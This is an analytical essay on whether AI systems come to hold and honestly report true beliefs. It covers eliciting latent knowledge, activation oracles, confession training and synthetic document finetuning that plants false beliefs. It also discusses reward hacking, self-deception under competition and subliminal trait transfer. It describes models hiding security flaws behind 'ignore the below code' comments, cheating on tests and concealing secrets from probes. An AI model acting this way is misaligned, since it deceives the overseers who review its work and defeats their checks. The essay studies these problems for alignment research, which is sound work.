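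An agent trained only to please the engineer may not have true beliefs about hidden faults. To predict the engineer's verdict, it needs to know what the engineer will notice, which may not include the fault. The vault's predictor is different because its other task, predicting the video, requires it to keep track of what the thief does. Accurate beliefs about things developers can't check have to come from tasks like this, where the hidden facts affect something the developers can score. Getting the system to report those beliefs is a separate problem.

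Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers share the same concepts, which makes honesty easier than it may be in practice. A system might track what is at every point in space, and someone would then have to translate its model into "the diamond is in a robber's bag". It might also use concepts with no human counterpart, in which case it isn't clear what an honest answer would be. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

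### Making training favour honesty

The theorem about perfect feedback depends largely on how it defines "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Given that definition, the result follows almost directly from the set-up, and it doesn't establish how probable the copying agent is. If training produced the honest code reviewer nine times out of ten, the theorem would still hold. The conclusion of the guidance argument is only that AI systems will *probably* have true beliefs, so a similar conclusion about honest reports could still be correct, but the developers would need a reason to believe that training is likely to produce the honest agent.

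A preference for simple solutions might provide such a reason. A human simulator has to contain a model of a person, including what the person knows about vaults and thieves. A direct translator needs only something like a dictionary, so a penalty on complexity should favour it.

Christiano and colleagues reply that the translator grows with the system's own model, while the simulator of a person doesn't. Suppose that the simulator takes 10 million numbers, and that the translator takes one number for every 100 parts of the system's model. The translator is simpler until the model has a billion parts. Beyond that, a penalty on complexity favours the simulator. A preference for simplicity could therefore produce honest answers in small systems but fail in larger ones, which would make early tests misleading.

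Penalising computation time looks somewhat better. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the translator can look that up, while the simulator has to infer it from the video as a person would. The translator can still be slower if the system's model is enormous and the training questions are easy for people. Christiano and colleagues thought that harder questions might give the translator a lasting advantage, but they left this open.

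They also considered penalising a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's calculations. The translator could answer as soon as the predictor had calculated whether the diamond would be stolen, while the simulator would have to wait until the predictor had calculated what the video would show. But if a thief disables the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond, the predictor can calculate that people will believe the diamond is safe before it can calculate whether the diamond is safe. The dishonest simulator could then answer sooner than the translator.

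A proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of situations in which the camera shows the same thing but the diamond is safe in only one. A human simulator gives the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. This would reward something like truth-tracking, but a reporter could also earn the reward by answering "stolen" when the diamond is safe and "safe" when it is stolen. Training on the easy cases would rule out these reversed answers in those cases, but not necessarily in others.

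All these proposals concern imagined systems. They show that training can be biased, but a developer would still have to find out which way a particular training method is biased.

### Reading the system's internal state

The theorems also assume that developers train only on the agent's behaviour. But developers can also inspect a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input, as researchers did with probes on the Othello networks. A probe answers one fixed question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations.

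An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Researchers insert the original model's activations at certain positions in the oracle's prompt and add a question in ordinary language. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions the original model had received, yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement was true, and requests for the words that came before or after the activations.

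They then tried the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, a model gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading internal states. The oracles beat methods of that kind on all three kinds of secret in the study. On one of the three, however, just prompting the model and reading its replies worked better than the oracles.

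Another test used models trained on facts about 100 fictional people. The oracles for three open models received activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name, and identified facts such as the person's favourite food about 14 per cent of the time. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35 per cent of the time. The open models answered more than 80 per cent of open-ended questions about these facts correctly. So asking a model can work much better than reading its activations when the model has no reason to hide the answer.

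Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrongly and don't express uncertainty. An oracle may also use the activations to reconstruct the text that the model was reading, then answer from that text, which researchers call *text inversion*. Such an oracle resembles the human simulator, because its answers reflect what someone could conclude from the visible evidence, not what the model has worked out. The tests with secrets guard against this, since the secrets appear nowhere in the text.

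Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, designed new training questions to reduce the problem. They had another language model split a model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part. The questions were supposed to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but possible to answer from its activations. Together with other changes, this raised the oracle's score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is the score for guessing, but the oracles still hallucinated often.

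Bauer and colleagues got more reliable answers from an oracle by questioning it repeatedly. On a secret-word test, a single answer was right 46.6 per cent of the time. When they asked ten times and kept an answer only if it came up at least eight times, 94.3 per cent of the kept answers were right, but they had to discard about four-fifths of the cases. They could measure this because they knew the secret words. If an oracle is consistently wrong about a subject, its answers will also agree, so this method won't catch the error.

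The theorems still partly apply to oracles, because developers train oracles on questions whose answers they already have. An oracle that reports what a model believes and one that reports what the developers would conclude can score equally well on those questions. Developers could avoid relying on human judgement by taking the answers from the model's later reasoning. But this trains the oracle to predict what the model will write, which is a poor guide to what the model believes if it writes dishonestly.

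Still, developers can test an oracle on models they have built with known secrets, which provides evidence that they couldn't get from behaviour alone. Karvonen and colleagues caution that these models are much simpler than commercial ones, since researchers trained each to have one narrow peculiarity. Bauer and colleagues expect more from natural language autoencoders, a newer method that learns to describe activations in words without people supplying the right descriptions.

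### Confessions and systems without goals

Developers can also try to separate the reward for honesty from the reward for success. In 2025, OpenAI researchers described training a model to write a confession after its answer, stating whether it had followed its instructions. The confession earns reward only for honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't lower the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated on a programming test can therefore admit it without losing reward.

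This is most promising for faults that are hard to find but easy to confirm. The engineer noticed only 20 per cent of the double-charging faults unaided. If the agent points to the line responsible, the engineer might confirm 90 per cent of them, and honesty would then receive more reward than concealment. But someone or something still has to judge whether the agent is being honest. If the judge can't tell a false denial from a true one, both receive the same reward, and the training could again teach the agent either to be honest or to copy the judge.

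In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different design, called Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own. It would form theories that explain its data and use them to answer questions with probabilities. Without goals, it should have no motive to deceive anyone.

Friedl and colleagues state that their results apply to such systems too, since a system can copy an evaluator's judgements without wanting anything. The human simulator in the vault likewise has no plan to deceive its owners. This objection is convincing if people grade the system's answers during training. It is less clear whether the objection applies if the system learns only by explaining observations, because its reward then doesn't depend on an evaluator's opinion of its answers. The harder problem in that case is finding out whether the system's label "the code is correct" means that the code is correct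 or only that an engineer would approve it.

### Moral questions

Even the developers' most careful judgements on moral questions may be unreliable. Dale and Saad explain why with an example. Suppose you discover that you believe baobab trees are native to Australia only because someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, our moral values have the same problem, because natural selection shaped them and it doesn't favour values for being true.

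Law's reply to Plantinga helps much less here. A person with false beliefs about where to find water may die of thirst, so natural selection has some tendency to favour true ones. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that there is no comparable reason to think knowing moral truths helped our ancestors reproduce. Favouring their relatives may have helped them reproduce whether or not doing so was morally right.

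Dale and Saad discuss how such arguments affect the choice of values for AI systems, but the arguments also affect developers who grade a system's moral beliefs. For example, some philosophers argue that the evolutionary origins of our attitudes to retribution, or of our preference for our own species, give us reason to doubt them. Suppose they are right about the preference for our own species, and raters reliably approve answers that understate the importance of animal suffering. A system can learn this mistake, and one that earned the highest reward would repeat it, even if it had somehow reached a better view.

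A developer might try to avoid the problem by telling the system to follow whatever moral theory is true. Dale and Saad point out that choosing this instruction is itself a value judgement, so a debunking argument that applies to all our values applies to this one too. The developer would also need a way to tell whether the system had found the true theory.

Dale and Saad acknowledge that these arguments are extremely controversial. Some critics object that the same reasoning would also undermine many of our other beliefs. Dale and Saad think the versions that target all values are arguably the least plausible. Versions that target only a few values are easier to accept, and we could still use our other values to correct those few. Even if an argument is unsound, a developer who has good but misleading evidence for it should be less confident about which values to give a system.

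The arguments are also weaker if moral facts depend on human attitudes, as facts about etiquette do. If evolution had given us different table manners, different manners would have been correct. Street herself favours a view of this kind, on which moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from people's attitudes. Human judgements would then help make moral answers true, but raters could still be wrong because their quick verdicts may differ from what the procedure would produce.

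If moral facts don't depend on attitudes, developers have fewer ways to discover their moral mistakes than their coding mistakes. A faulty payment program will eventually charge someone twice, and the customer will complain. It is hard to think of a similar event that would reveal a moral error shared by everyone involved. Hiring more raters wouldn't help if they all had the same evolved bias, because their agreement would only make the bias easier for a system to learn.

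## False beliefs planted on purpose

Raters who share a bias teach a system their mistake unintentionally, but developers can also teach it falsehoods on purpose. Researchers have planted false claims in language models about elections, drug trials, gravity and the right oven temperature for cakes. Because they know what they planted, they can measure how much control training gives them over a model's beliefs. The guidance argument depends on developers having this control and using it in favour of the truth.

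### Forty thousand documents about cakes

The main method is *synthetic document finetuning*. Finetuning is further training on a comparatively small set of texts. Suppose researchers want a model to believe that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They first write several paragraphs describing a world where this is true. A language model then lists kinds of documents that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, and writes thousands of them. Finally, the researchers train the target model to predict the text of these documents, as in pretraining.

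A model predicts these documents better if it assigns a higher probability to 450°F than to 350°F. Ordinary prediction training therefore favours the false belief, even if nobody rewards the model for telling users about 450°F.

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, used this method at Anthropic, mostly on Claude Haiku 3.5. Later that year, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested planted beliefs more thoroughly, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the models on 40,000 documents per claim, each about 500 tokens (word fragments). Writing the documents for one claim cost about $80, or $16 with a cheaper model. Models typically began to adopt a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

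Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents to find out what made them effective. Stating the claim clearly and consistently helped a great deal, but it made no difference whether the documents mentioned famous people and institutions, invented ones or none. A model trained on rewordings of a single description did about as well on direct questions as one trained on varied documents, but it was much worse at applying the claim to related subjects. The taxi networks likewise handled detours better after training on more varied routes.

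Most worryingly, models can learn false claims even from documents labelled as false. In one version of the experiment, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false, but the notice weakened belief only in the most absurd claims. When asked whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised that they were false, yet training on them still changed what the models believed. Planting failed completely only when the researchers trained a model on chats instead of documents and told it in each one to pretend that the claim was true.

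### How deep the beliefs went

Wang and colleagues planted false claims of varying plausibility in models and then asked the models about them in several ways. The models' answers mostly fitted the planted claims. In the hardest test, the models had to choose the more likely of two detailed accounts, one true and one false, shown side by side. They chose the true account more often when the type of claim was less plausible. For example, one set of documents stated that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it weakens with the square. Haiku 3.5 then used the cubic law to solve a physics problem, but rejected it in the side-by-side test.

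A model can even act on a claim that it would reject on reflection. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues planted the claim that human reviewers always skip code below a comment such as "ignore the below code", and instructed the model to hide security flaws in its programs. The model sometimes added these comments to its code, although it almost always recognised the claim as false in the side-by-side test. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a partial replication of the study, concludes that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs, and that the core problem in this research is measuring them.

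Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false claims, one at a time, and measured the depth of each belief in three ways. The first was whether the model used the claim in related work. For example, they asked for smart oven code or a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The models usually relied on the planted claims. One model had learned the false claim that traders unconsciously prefer prices that follow the Fibonacci sequence. When the researchers asked it to estimate the tuition revenue of graduate programmes in psychology and finance, it explained the demand for them by citing brain scans from the invented world.

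The researchers also tested whether the beliefs held up when challenged. They told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Most planted beliefs survived all three tests, and the models often tried to persuade the opposing model that the claim was true.

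The remaining test used a probe on the network's internal state. The probe, trained on ordinary true and false statements, classified most of the planted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe gave similar results for models that had only read the claims in their instructions, and those models often abandoned the claims when challenged.

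Slocum and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test. They planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in one smaller model, then trained probes to find any simple difference between truth and falsehood that also held for new subjects. The table combines these results with those of the challenges.

| Kind of false claim | Example | When challenged | Did the stricter probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
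| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually survived | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually survived | In two cases out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually survived | Yes |
| Absurd claim | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often broke down | Yes |

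The model may have believed the claim even where the probes found a difference. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" more often than ordinary web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probes picked up traces of this. The claim's plausibility affected how well the planting worked on nearly every measure. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the variation.

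### Prompts and edited weights

Developers can change what a model says more easily by giving it instructions than by finetuning it. Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each false claim and used the most effective one. Models given these instructions applied the claim to related subjects about as well as the finetuned models did. But they often abandoned the claim when the researchers challenged them, so their underlying beliefs probably hadn't changed.

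Direct editing did worse. This method changes the specific weights that connect a subject with a fact about it, so that the model associates "cake baking" with 450°F instead of 350°F. It can handle short substitutions, but the planted claims were whole stories, which the researchers had to break into single sentences. An edit such as "the amendment passed by 52 per cent to 48" doesn't specify which amendment, and adding that detail makes the edit less precise. The edited models often learned one piece of a story without the rest.

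In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to use a prompt to implant false beliefs as deeply as finetuning does. They trained one small model on documents about thousands of false claims, always placing the relevant claim in a marked part of the prompt. They hoped the model would then treat any new claim placed there as its own knowledge. They counted a success only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions about new claims, the original model succeeded 9 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 claims and 86 per cent after 10,000.

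These beliefs were shallower than those planted by ordinary finetuning, and the model gave them up more readily when a user pushed back. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt, which raised its scores on several tests. They caution that the higher scores are harder to trust, because they had trained the model on the behaviour they used to measure belief. If the method improves, though, whoever writes the prompt could choose a model's beliefs for each conversation, and the original developers' efforts to make the model accurate would protect users much less.

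Planting one claim can also disturb other beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger found that ordinary synthetic document finetuning made models worse at telling real things from invented ones, even ones unrelated to the planted claim. *What happens when you train models on false facts* compares two small models. The smaller one adjusted related beliefs to fit the new claim but also changed beliefs that should have stayed the same. The larger one mostly left unrelated beliefs alone but didn't always adjust the related ones.

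### Would a better reasoner notice?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accept that training on chosen text might make a version of ChatGPT really believe that the Earth is flat. They don't expect the belief to last as the system gets better at thinking, because the mechanisms that make it good at prediction would also correct the error. In the same way, a scientist who forgot the Earth's shape would rediscover it. They add that even someone whose neurons prevented them from concluding that the Earth is round might notice that something was wrong.

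Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that a small discrepancy can be enough to expose a false theory. Newton's theory worked almost everywhere, but a tiny anomaly in Mercury's orbit helped Einstein show that it was wrong, and the flat-Earth theory has far larger problems. They think a far-future civilisation that truly understood minds could build a brilliant mind with one planted error, but that developers using anything like today's methods probably couldn't.

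A planted error, such as the cubic law of gravity, can conflict with the rest of a model's knowledge. Under that law, the time a planet takes to complete a circular orbit would grow with the square of its distance from the Sun. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year would last about 27 Earth years, but it actually lasts about 12. A model that knows these figures and can do the calculation could use them to reject the claim. The researchers can invent an explanation for Jupiter's year, but some consequences of that explanation will also conflict with what the model knows. A false claim about events after the training data ends may conflict with very little of the model's knowledge.

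The experiments partly fit this argument. The claims that broke down mostly contradicted basic knowledge, and the failure of direct editing suggests that a belief isn't a single entry that someone can cleanly replace. But Yudkowsky and Soares also expect planted errors to become harder to maintain as systems become more capable, and the experiments showed no sign of this. Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in models with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights, and the larger models believed them at least as much as the smaller ones. Wang and colleagues found that belief in absurd claims stayed roughly constant from Claude Haiku 3 to the more capable Claude Sonnet 3.5.

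Larger models also learn more from the same documents, which may have hidden any improvement in their ability to spot errors. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and much more capable ones have replaced them.

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether longer reasoning weakens planted beliefs. They planted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and told it to think critically and look for contradictions. None of the four methods they used to make it reason for longer consistently weakened its belief. The model switched between the true and false answers during its reasoning in at most about 10 per cent of cases, and on the more plausible claims these switches were usually from the true answer to the false one. In one case its reasoning mentioned the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still chose 450°F.

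The test stopped at 1,200 tokens, or about 900 words, because the model only repeated itself after that. The researchers suggest that current training gives models little reason to question their own beliefs. If so, the result reflects how developers trained these models more than what a good reasoner would do. Developers might train future models to examine their beliefs to improve their judgement, or they might find that this skill helps with too few tasks to be worth training.

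Outside evidence had a much larger effect. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the finetuned models often dropped the planted claim. But when the search returned the false account, unmodified models usually adopted it about as readily. The models deferred to whatever the search returned, true or false, so they weren't correcting errors in the way that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

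None of these experiments tested the most important part of the argument, which is about systems that keep learning. To test it, researchers would have to plant a false belief, train the model for a long time on tasks where the belief causes failures, and check whether the model still held it. The theorems about successful agents suggest that it wouldn't if it had to succeed in every situation where the error mattered. But a false belief that rarely reduces the system's reward could last much longer, as the false streets did in the taxi networks.

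The planted claims were also mostly isolated facts. A whole outlook, or a belief about what is good, may be harder to plant. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to teach a model that *reward hacking*, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find those flaws. The attempt used about ten times as much synthetic text as Slocum and colleagues used for each claim. The researchers hoped that a model with this belief could learn to exploit flaws without misbehaving more widely, but the training didn't prevent the wider misbehaviour.

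### One method for truth and falsehood

These experiments support the guidance argument's assumption that developers can shape what a system believes. Researchers changed a model's belief using text that cost less than $100. The new belief affected the model's reasoning and usually persisted despite arguments against it. The method also works for true claims. Wang and colleagues found that synthetic documents taught models about real recent events as well as genuine documents did, and sometimes better.

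But the same power makes guidance dangerous if developers don't want the truth or can't recognise it. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that training Claude on documents that merely discussed its tendency to reward hack could make it do so more or less often. Developers can also shape values this way. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the rules each model should follow. Two models then given identical training in good behaviour could still adopt different values, depending on which rules their documents had discussed.

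Even well-meaning developers have reasons to plant falsehoods. Wang and colleagues taught a model false instructions for making dangerous things, so that anyone who got past its safeguards would learn nothing useful. Its Molotov cocktail recipe listed orange juice, baking soda and mint leaves. They also suggest giving untrustworthy models false beliefs about a laboratory's security, which would make the models easier to monitor. In these cases *aim* is false by design. A developer concerned about safety has the most reason to deceive a system about its own situation.

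A company could use the same method for profit. One false claim that Slocum and colleagues planted was that an advisory committee had unanimously backed Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, after strong trial results. Its approval was actually controversial, and the manufacturer later withdrew the drug. In one example, a user asks only how American regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases, and the model holds up Relyvrio as a good example, citing a "remarkable" 37 per cent reduction in patients' decline. Training the model to be honest wouldn't help the user, because the model would be reporting what it believes.

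Outsiders would have some chance of catching this. Slocum and colleagues found that asking a model whether it held any surprising beliefs often exposed the planted one, probably because the synthetic documents repeatedly described it as surprising. A developer who wanted to hide the belief could remove such words. Mixing in ordinary web text and starting every synthetic document with the same marker also made models much less likely to bring up the planted claim unprompted. Even the stricter probes missed the most plausible falsehoods, so the claims most likely to fool users are also the hardest for an auditor to find.

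Planting falsehoods could eventually make it harder to teach systems the truth. Wang and colleagues warn that if language models come to expect people to tamper with their beliefs, they may trust people less in general. The researchers recommend caution about using the method outside research. They suggest that a developer who does use it in a widely available product should tell the model and the public that it has done so, without necessarily revealing which claims are false.

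## AI systems that help train their successors

In most of the experiments so far, people chose the training data and decided what counted as a good answer. AI systems now do part of this work by writing training text, running experiments and grading other models' answers. Whether *persistence* holds depends on what happens to beliefs once AI systems make more of the decisions about training.

### How much of the work AI systems do

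In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research and development is done by its model Claude. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that, according to the company, Claude "led" 26 per cent of this work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close human direction, but it did none of the work fully autonomously.

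These are Anthropic's own figures. A Chinese news article, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. If Claude models tend to overrate their own contribution, using two of them doesn't remove the bias.

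OpenAI said in the same month that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. People intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. In a follow-up with the same main title, OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on tasks of this length without human intervention rose from 13 per cent in March to 35 per cent in October. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently finished work can still contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

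The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote after 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remain in control and use AI largely as an assistant.

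None of these figures measures who decides what counts as true. A developer who delegates all the programming but writes the tests for accuracy still influences what the successor learns to believe. Having AI systems write the tests and the answers too would be a bigger change, because a successor would then learn whatever its predecessor believed.

People could check samples of that work, but sampling misses some kinds of error. Suppose an AI system writes 10,000 training questions with answers, and a person checks 200 of them at random. If 2 per cent of the answers are wrong, the person will find about four errors and know to look further. But if the system is wrong about one narrow subject that affects only five questions, there is a 90 per cent chance that the person sees none of them. The successor then learns all five wrong answers, and may later write more questions based on them.

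### A start that is good enough

Optimists expect a system that starts well to find and correct errors like these. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) notes that an AI might start with the wrong rules for judging hypotheses. He hopes that many different starting rules would still lead to similar beliefs, since enough evidence would outweigh moderate differences between the rules. He argues more generally that designers should aim for a system sound enough to recognise its own failings, so that it could gradually repair itself.

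Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, shows how this could work. It can be written as

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true / its probability if the hypothesis is false)

Suppose that two AI systems disagree about whether a drug works. One starts with even odds that it works and the other with odds of one to a million. They then see nine independent trial results, each ten times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. The first system's odds are now a billion to one and the second's are a thousand to one, so both are more than 99.8 per cent confident that it works. A third system that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero however many successful trials it sees, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero.

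Bostrom gives the example of an AI that assigns zero probability to the universe being infinite. No astronomical evidence could change this belief, yet the AI might be highly effective at nearly everything else. He compares such a system to a quick-witted person whose whole outlook is based on a false dogma. This is a direct problem for *persistence*, because such an error could survive any amount of further learning without making the system noticeably less capable.

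A system that gives every hypothesis some probability above zero can still keep a false belief if it distrusts the evidence. Suppose it suspects a drug's manufacturer of faking all its trials. It then expects favourable results whether or not the drug works, so the ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and the results don't change its belief about the drug. The system might still learn the truth from another source, but only if it looks for one and trusts it.

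Training by reward can reinforce only what a system actually tries, so an explanation the system is very unlikely to try is, in practice, like a hypothesis with zero probability. This is true even though neural networks don't store a list of hypotheses with probabilities, and a language model normally gives every possible next word a probability slightly above zero. If a model would consider a certain explanation once in a billion attempts, and training includes a million attempts, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the explanation will come up. Training will almost certainly never reward it, even if it is correct.

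So a good start requires an ability to find errors, as well as few errors to begin with. A simple calculation shows that the ability matters more in the long run. Suppose that 10 per cent of a system's beliefs are false. Each generation corrects half of the errors it inherits and adds new ones amounting to 2 per cent of its beliefs. The share of false beliefs falls to 7 per cent, then 5.5 per cent, and settles at 4. If each generation corrects only a tenth of the inherited errors, the share climbs toward 20 per cent. In general, if e is the share of new errors and c is the fraction of old errors that each generation corrects, the share of false beliefs settles at

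e / c

The starting share doesn't appear in this formula, so in this model the accuracy that human developers produce early on has a lasting effect only if it makes later systems better at correcting errors or less likely to add them. Errors that no generation can detect accumulate. Real systems won't follow this rule exactly, but the calculation shows what would have to be true for the optimistic prediction to hold. The evidence for that prediction is thin so far, since models with planted false beliefs rarely corrected them by reasoning alone, though they often did so when a search returned a detailed account of the truth.

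### What competition selects

The pessimistic view is that competition will undo the developers' work. Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems are likely to meet the only three conditions natural selection needs: the systems vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. Later systems can resemble earlier ones without being literal copies, because AI systems that design their successors, or write the data that train them, also pass on their traits.

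He cites the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If z is the trait, w is the number of successors each system has, and Δz is how much a successor's trait differs from its predecessor's, then

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

The first term, in which w̄ is the average of w, measures whether systems with more of the trait have more successors. The second measures how the trait changes between a system and its successors. Suppose that half of all AI systems have 5 per cent false beliefs and 10 successors each, while the other half have 8 per cent false beliefs but are cheaper and have 15 successors each. Competition alone raises the average from 6.5 to 6.8 per cent. But if each successor's share of false beliefs is one percentage point lower than its predecessor's, the average falls to 5.8 per cent. Average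 accuracy can therefore rise even when competition favours less accurate systems, so Hendrycks's argument doesn't settle the question without an estimate of how well each generation corrects its predecessors' errors.

It is also uncertain whether competition favours inaccuracy. Hendrycks lists accuracy, efficiency and adaptability among the traits that help a system spread, but he also lists merely appearing useful. Whether accuracy matters more than appearing useful depends on whether customers can tell the difference.

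Hendrycks also claims that competition may favour self-deception. The biologist Robert Trivers argued that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Liars give themselves away, for example by speaking in a higher voice, but people who believe the falsehood they are telling don't. Hendrycks extends this argument to AI systems. Even if developers could read a system's beliefs and ensure that it reported them honestly, they probably wouldn't stop a dangerous plan that the system sincerely believed was safe.

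This example shows when self-deception would benefit an AI system. Suppose AI systems compete for contracts by stating how reliable they are. An honest system wins 10 contracts. A lying system wins 20, unless an inspector catches it, and then it wins none. A self-deceiving system also wins 20 and always passes inspection, but it overestimates itself and so makes bad decisions that lose it d contracts.

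| Chance that the inspector catches a liar | Honest | Lying | Self-deceiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 20 | 20 − d |
| 70% | 10 | 6 | 20 − d |

Without inspection, lying is better than self-deception because the liar can still use its accurate beliefs in its decisions. A good inspector makes self-deception the best strategy whenever d is below 10. Evans and colleagues' strategic delusion has a similar cause, since it arises when developers reward both honesty and a falsehood.

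Developers can remove the advantage of exaggerated claims by comparing each system's claims with its record. A system that promised 99 per cent reliability and delivered 90 would then lose contracts whether it had lied or believed its own promise. This works when developers can eventually check a claim against results, but it is much harder for a claim such as "this plan is safe in the long run".

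The analogy with human evolution has other weaknesses. As an example of self-deception, Hendrycks cites the 94 per cent of academics who placed themselves in the top half of their field. This is evidence that academics overrate themselves, but not that they do so because it helps them deceive others. He also imagines AI generations that last minutes. The Indian Express reports that METR found three unreleased Anthropic models whose training finished between July and October 2026. That is fast for an industry, but natural selection can do little in three generations. For now, training shapes models far more than competition between finished models does, and people still decide which models to keep. His argument becomes stronger if AI systems come to make those decisions and nobody compares their claims with results.

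### An owl in the numbers

Beliefs and other traits can also pass from one model to the next without competition, and without anyone noticing. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything from its answers that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on 10,000 of these lists. This copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before the training.

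Harmful traits spread in the same way. The researchers trained a teacher to write insecure code, which also made it express harmful views on other subjects. A student trained on number lists from this teacher gave harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Searching the data for bad content wouldn't have helped, because the effect didn't depend on what the numbers meant.

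The effect largely depended on the teacher and student starting from the same or nearly the same weights. Lists from GPT-4.1 nano didn't pass on the preference to a model from a different family. Cloud and colleagues also prove that if a teacher has moved slightly from the shared starting weights, a small training step toward imitating its outputs, on any subject, can't move the student away from what the teacher learned and will generally move it closer.

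A network with two weights, a and b, shows why. Suppose that a + b determines the numbers it outputs and b alone determines the strength of its preference for owls. Teacher and student both start with a and b at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its b to 1, so its a + b is also 1. Training the student to match this total raises both of its weights equally, to 0.5, so it acquires half the teacher's preference for owls without seeing any mention of them. If the student had started with both weights at 1, matching the same total would have lowered its b to 0.5 and weakened its preference for owls.

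The language-model experiments tested preferences and harmful tendencies, so they don't establish that false beliefs about facts spread in the same way. The proof gives some reason to expect that they do, since it covers any small change in the weights. Knowledge also spread this way in another experiment. The researchers took a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and used images of random noise to train a student to match only some extra outputs of that network, which had nothing to do with digits. The student could then recognise more than half of real digits, provided that it had the same starting weights as the first network.

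The practical risk for the guidance argument is greatest when a company trains several versions of one pretrained model on one another's outputs. Pretraining a new model from different starting weights should remove most of this hidden channel, though the new model can still learn from what the old one openly writes. The channel may also be fragile. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes, such as rewording the prompts, usually suppressed it.

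### Training on a predecessor's text

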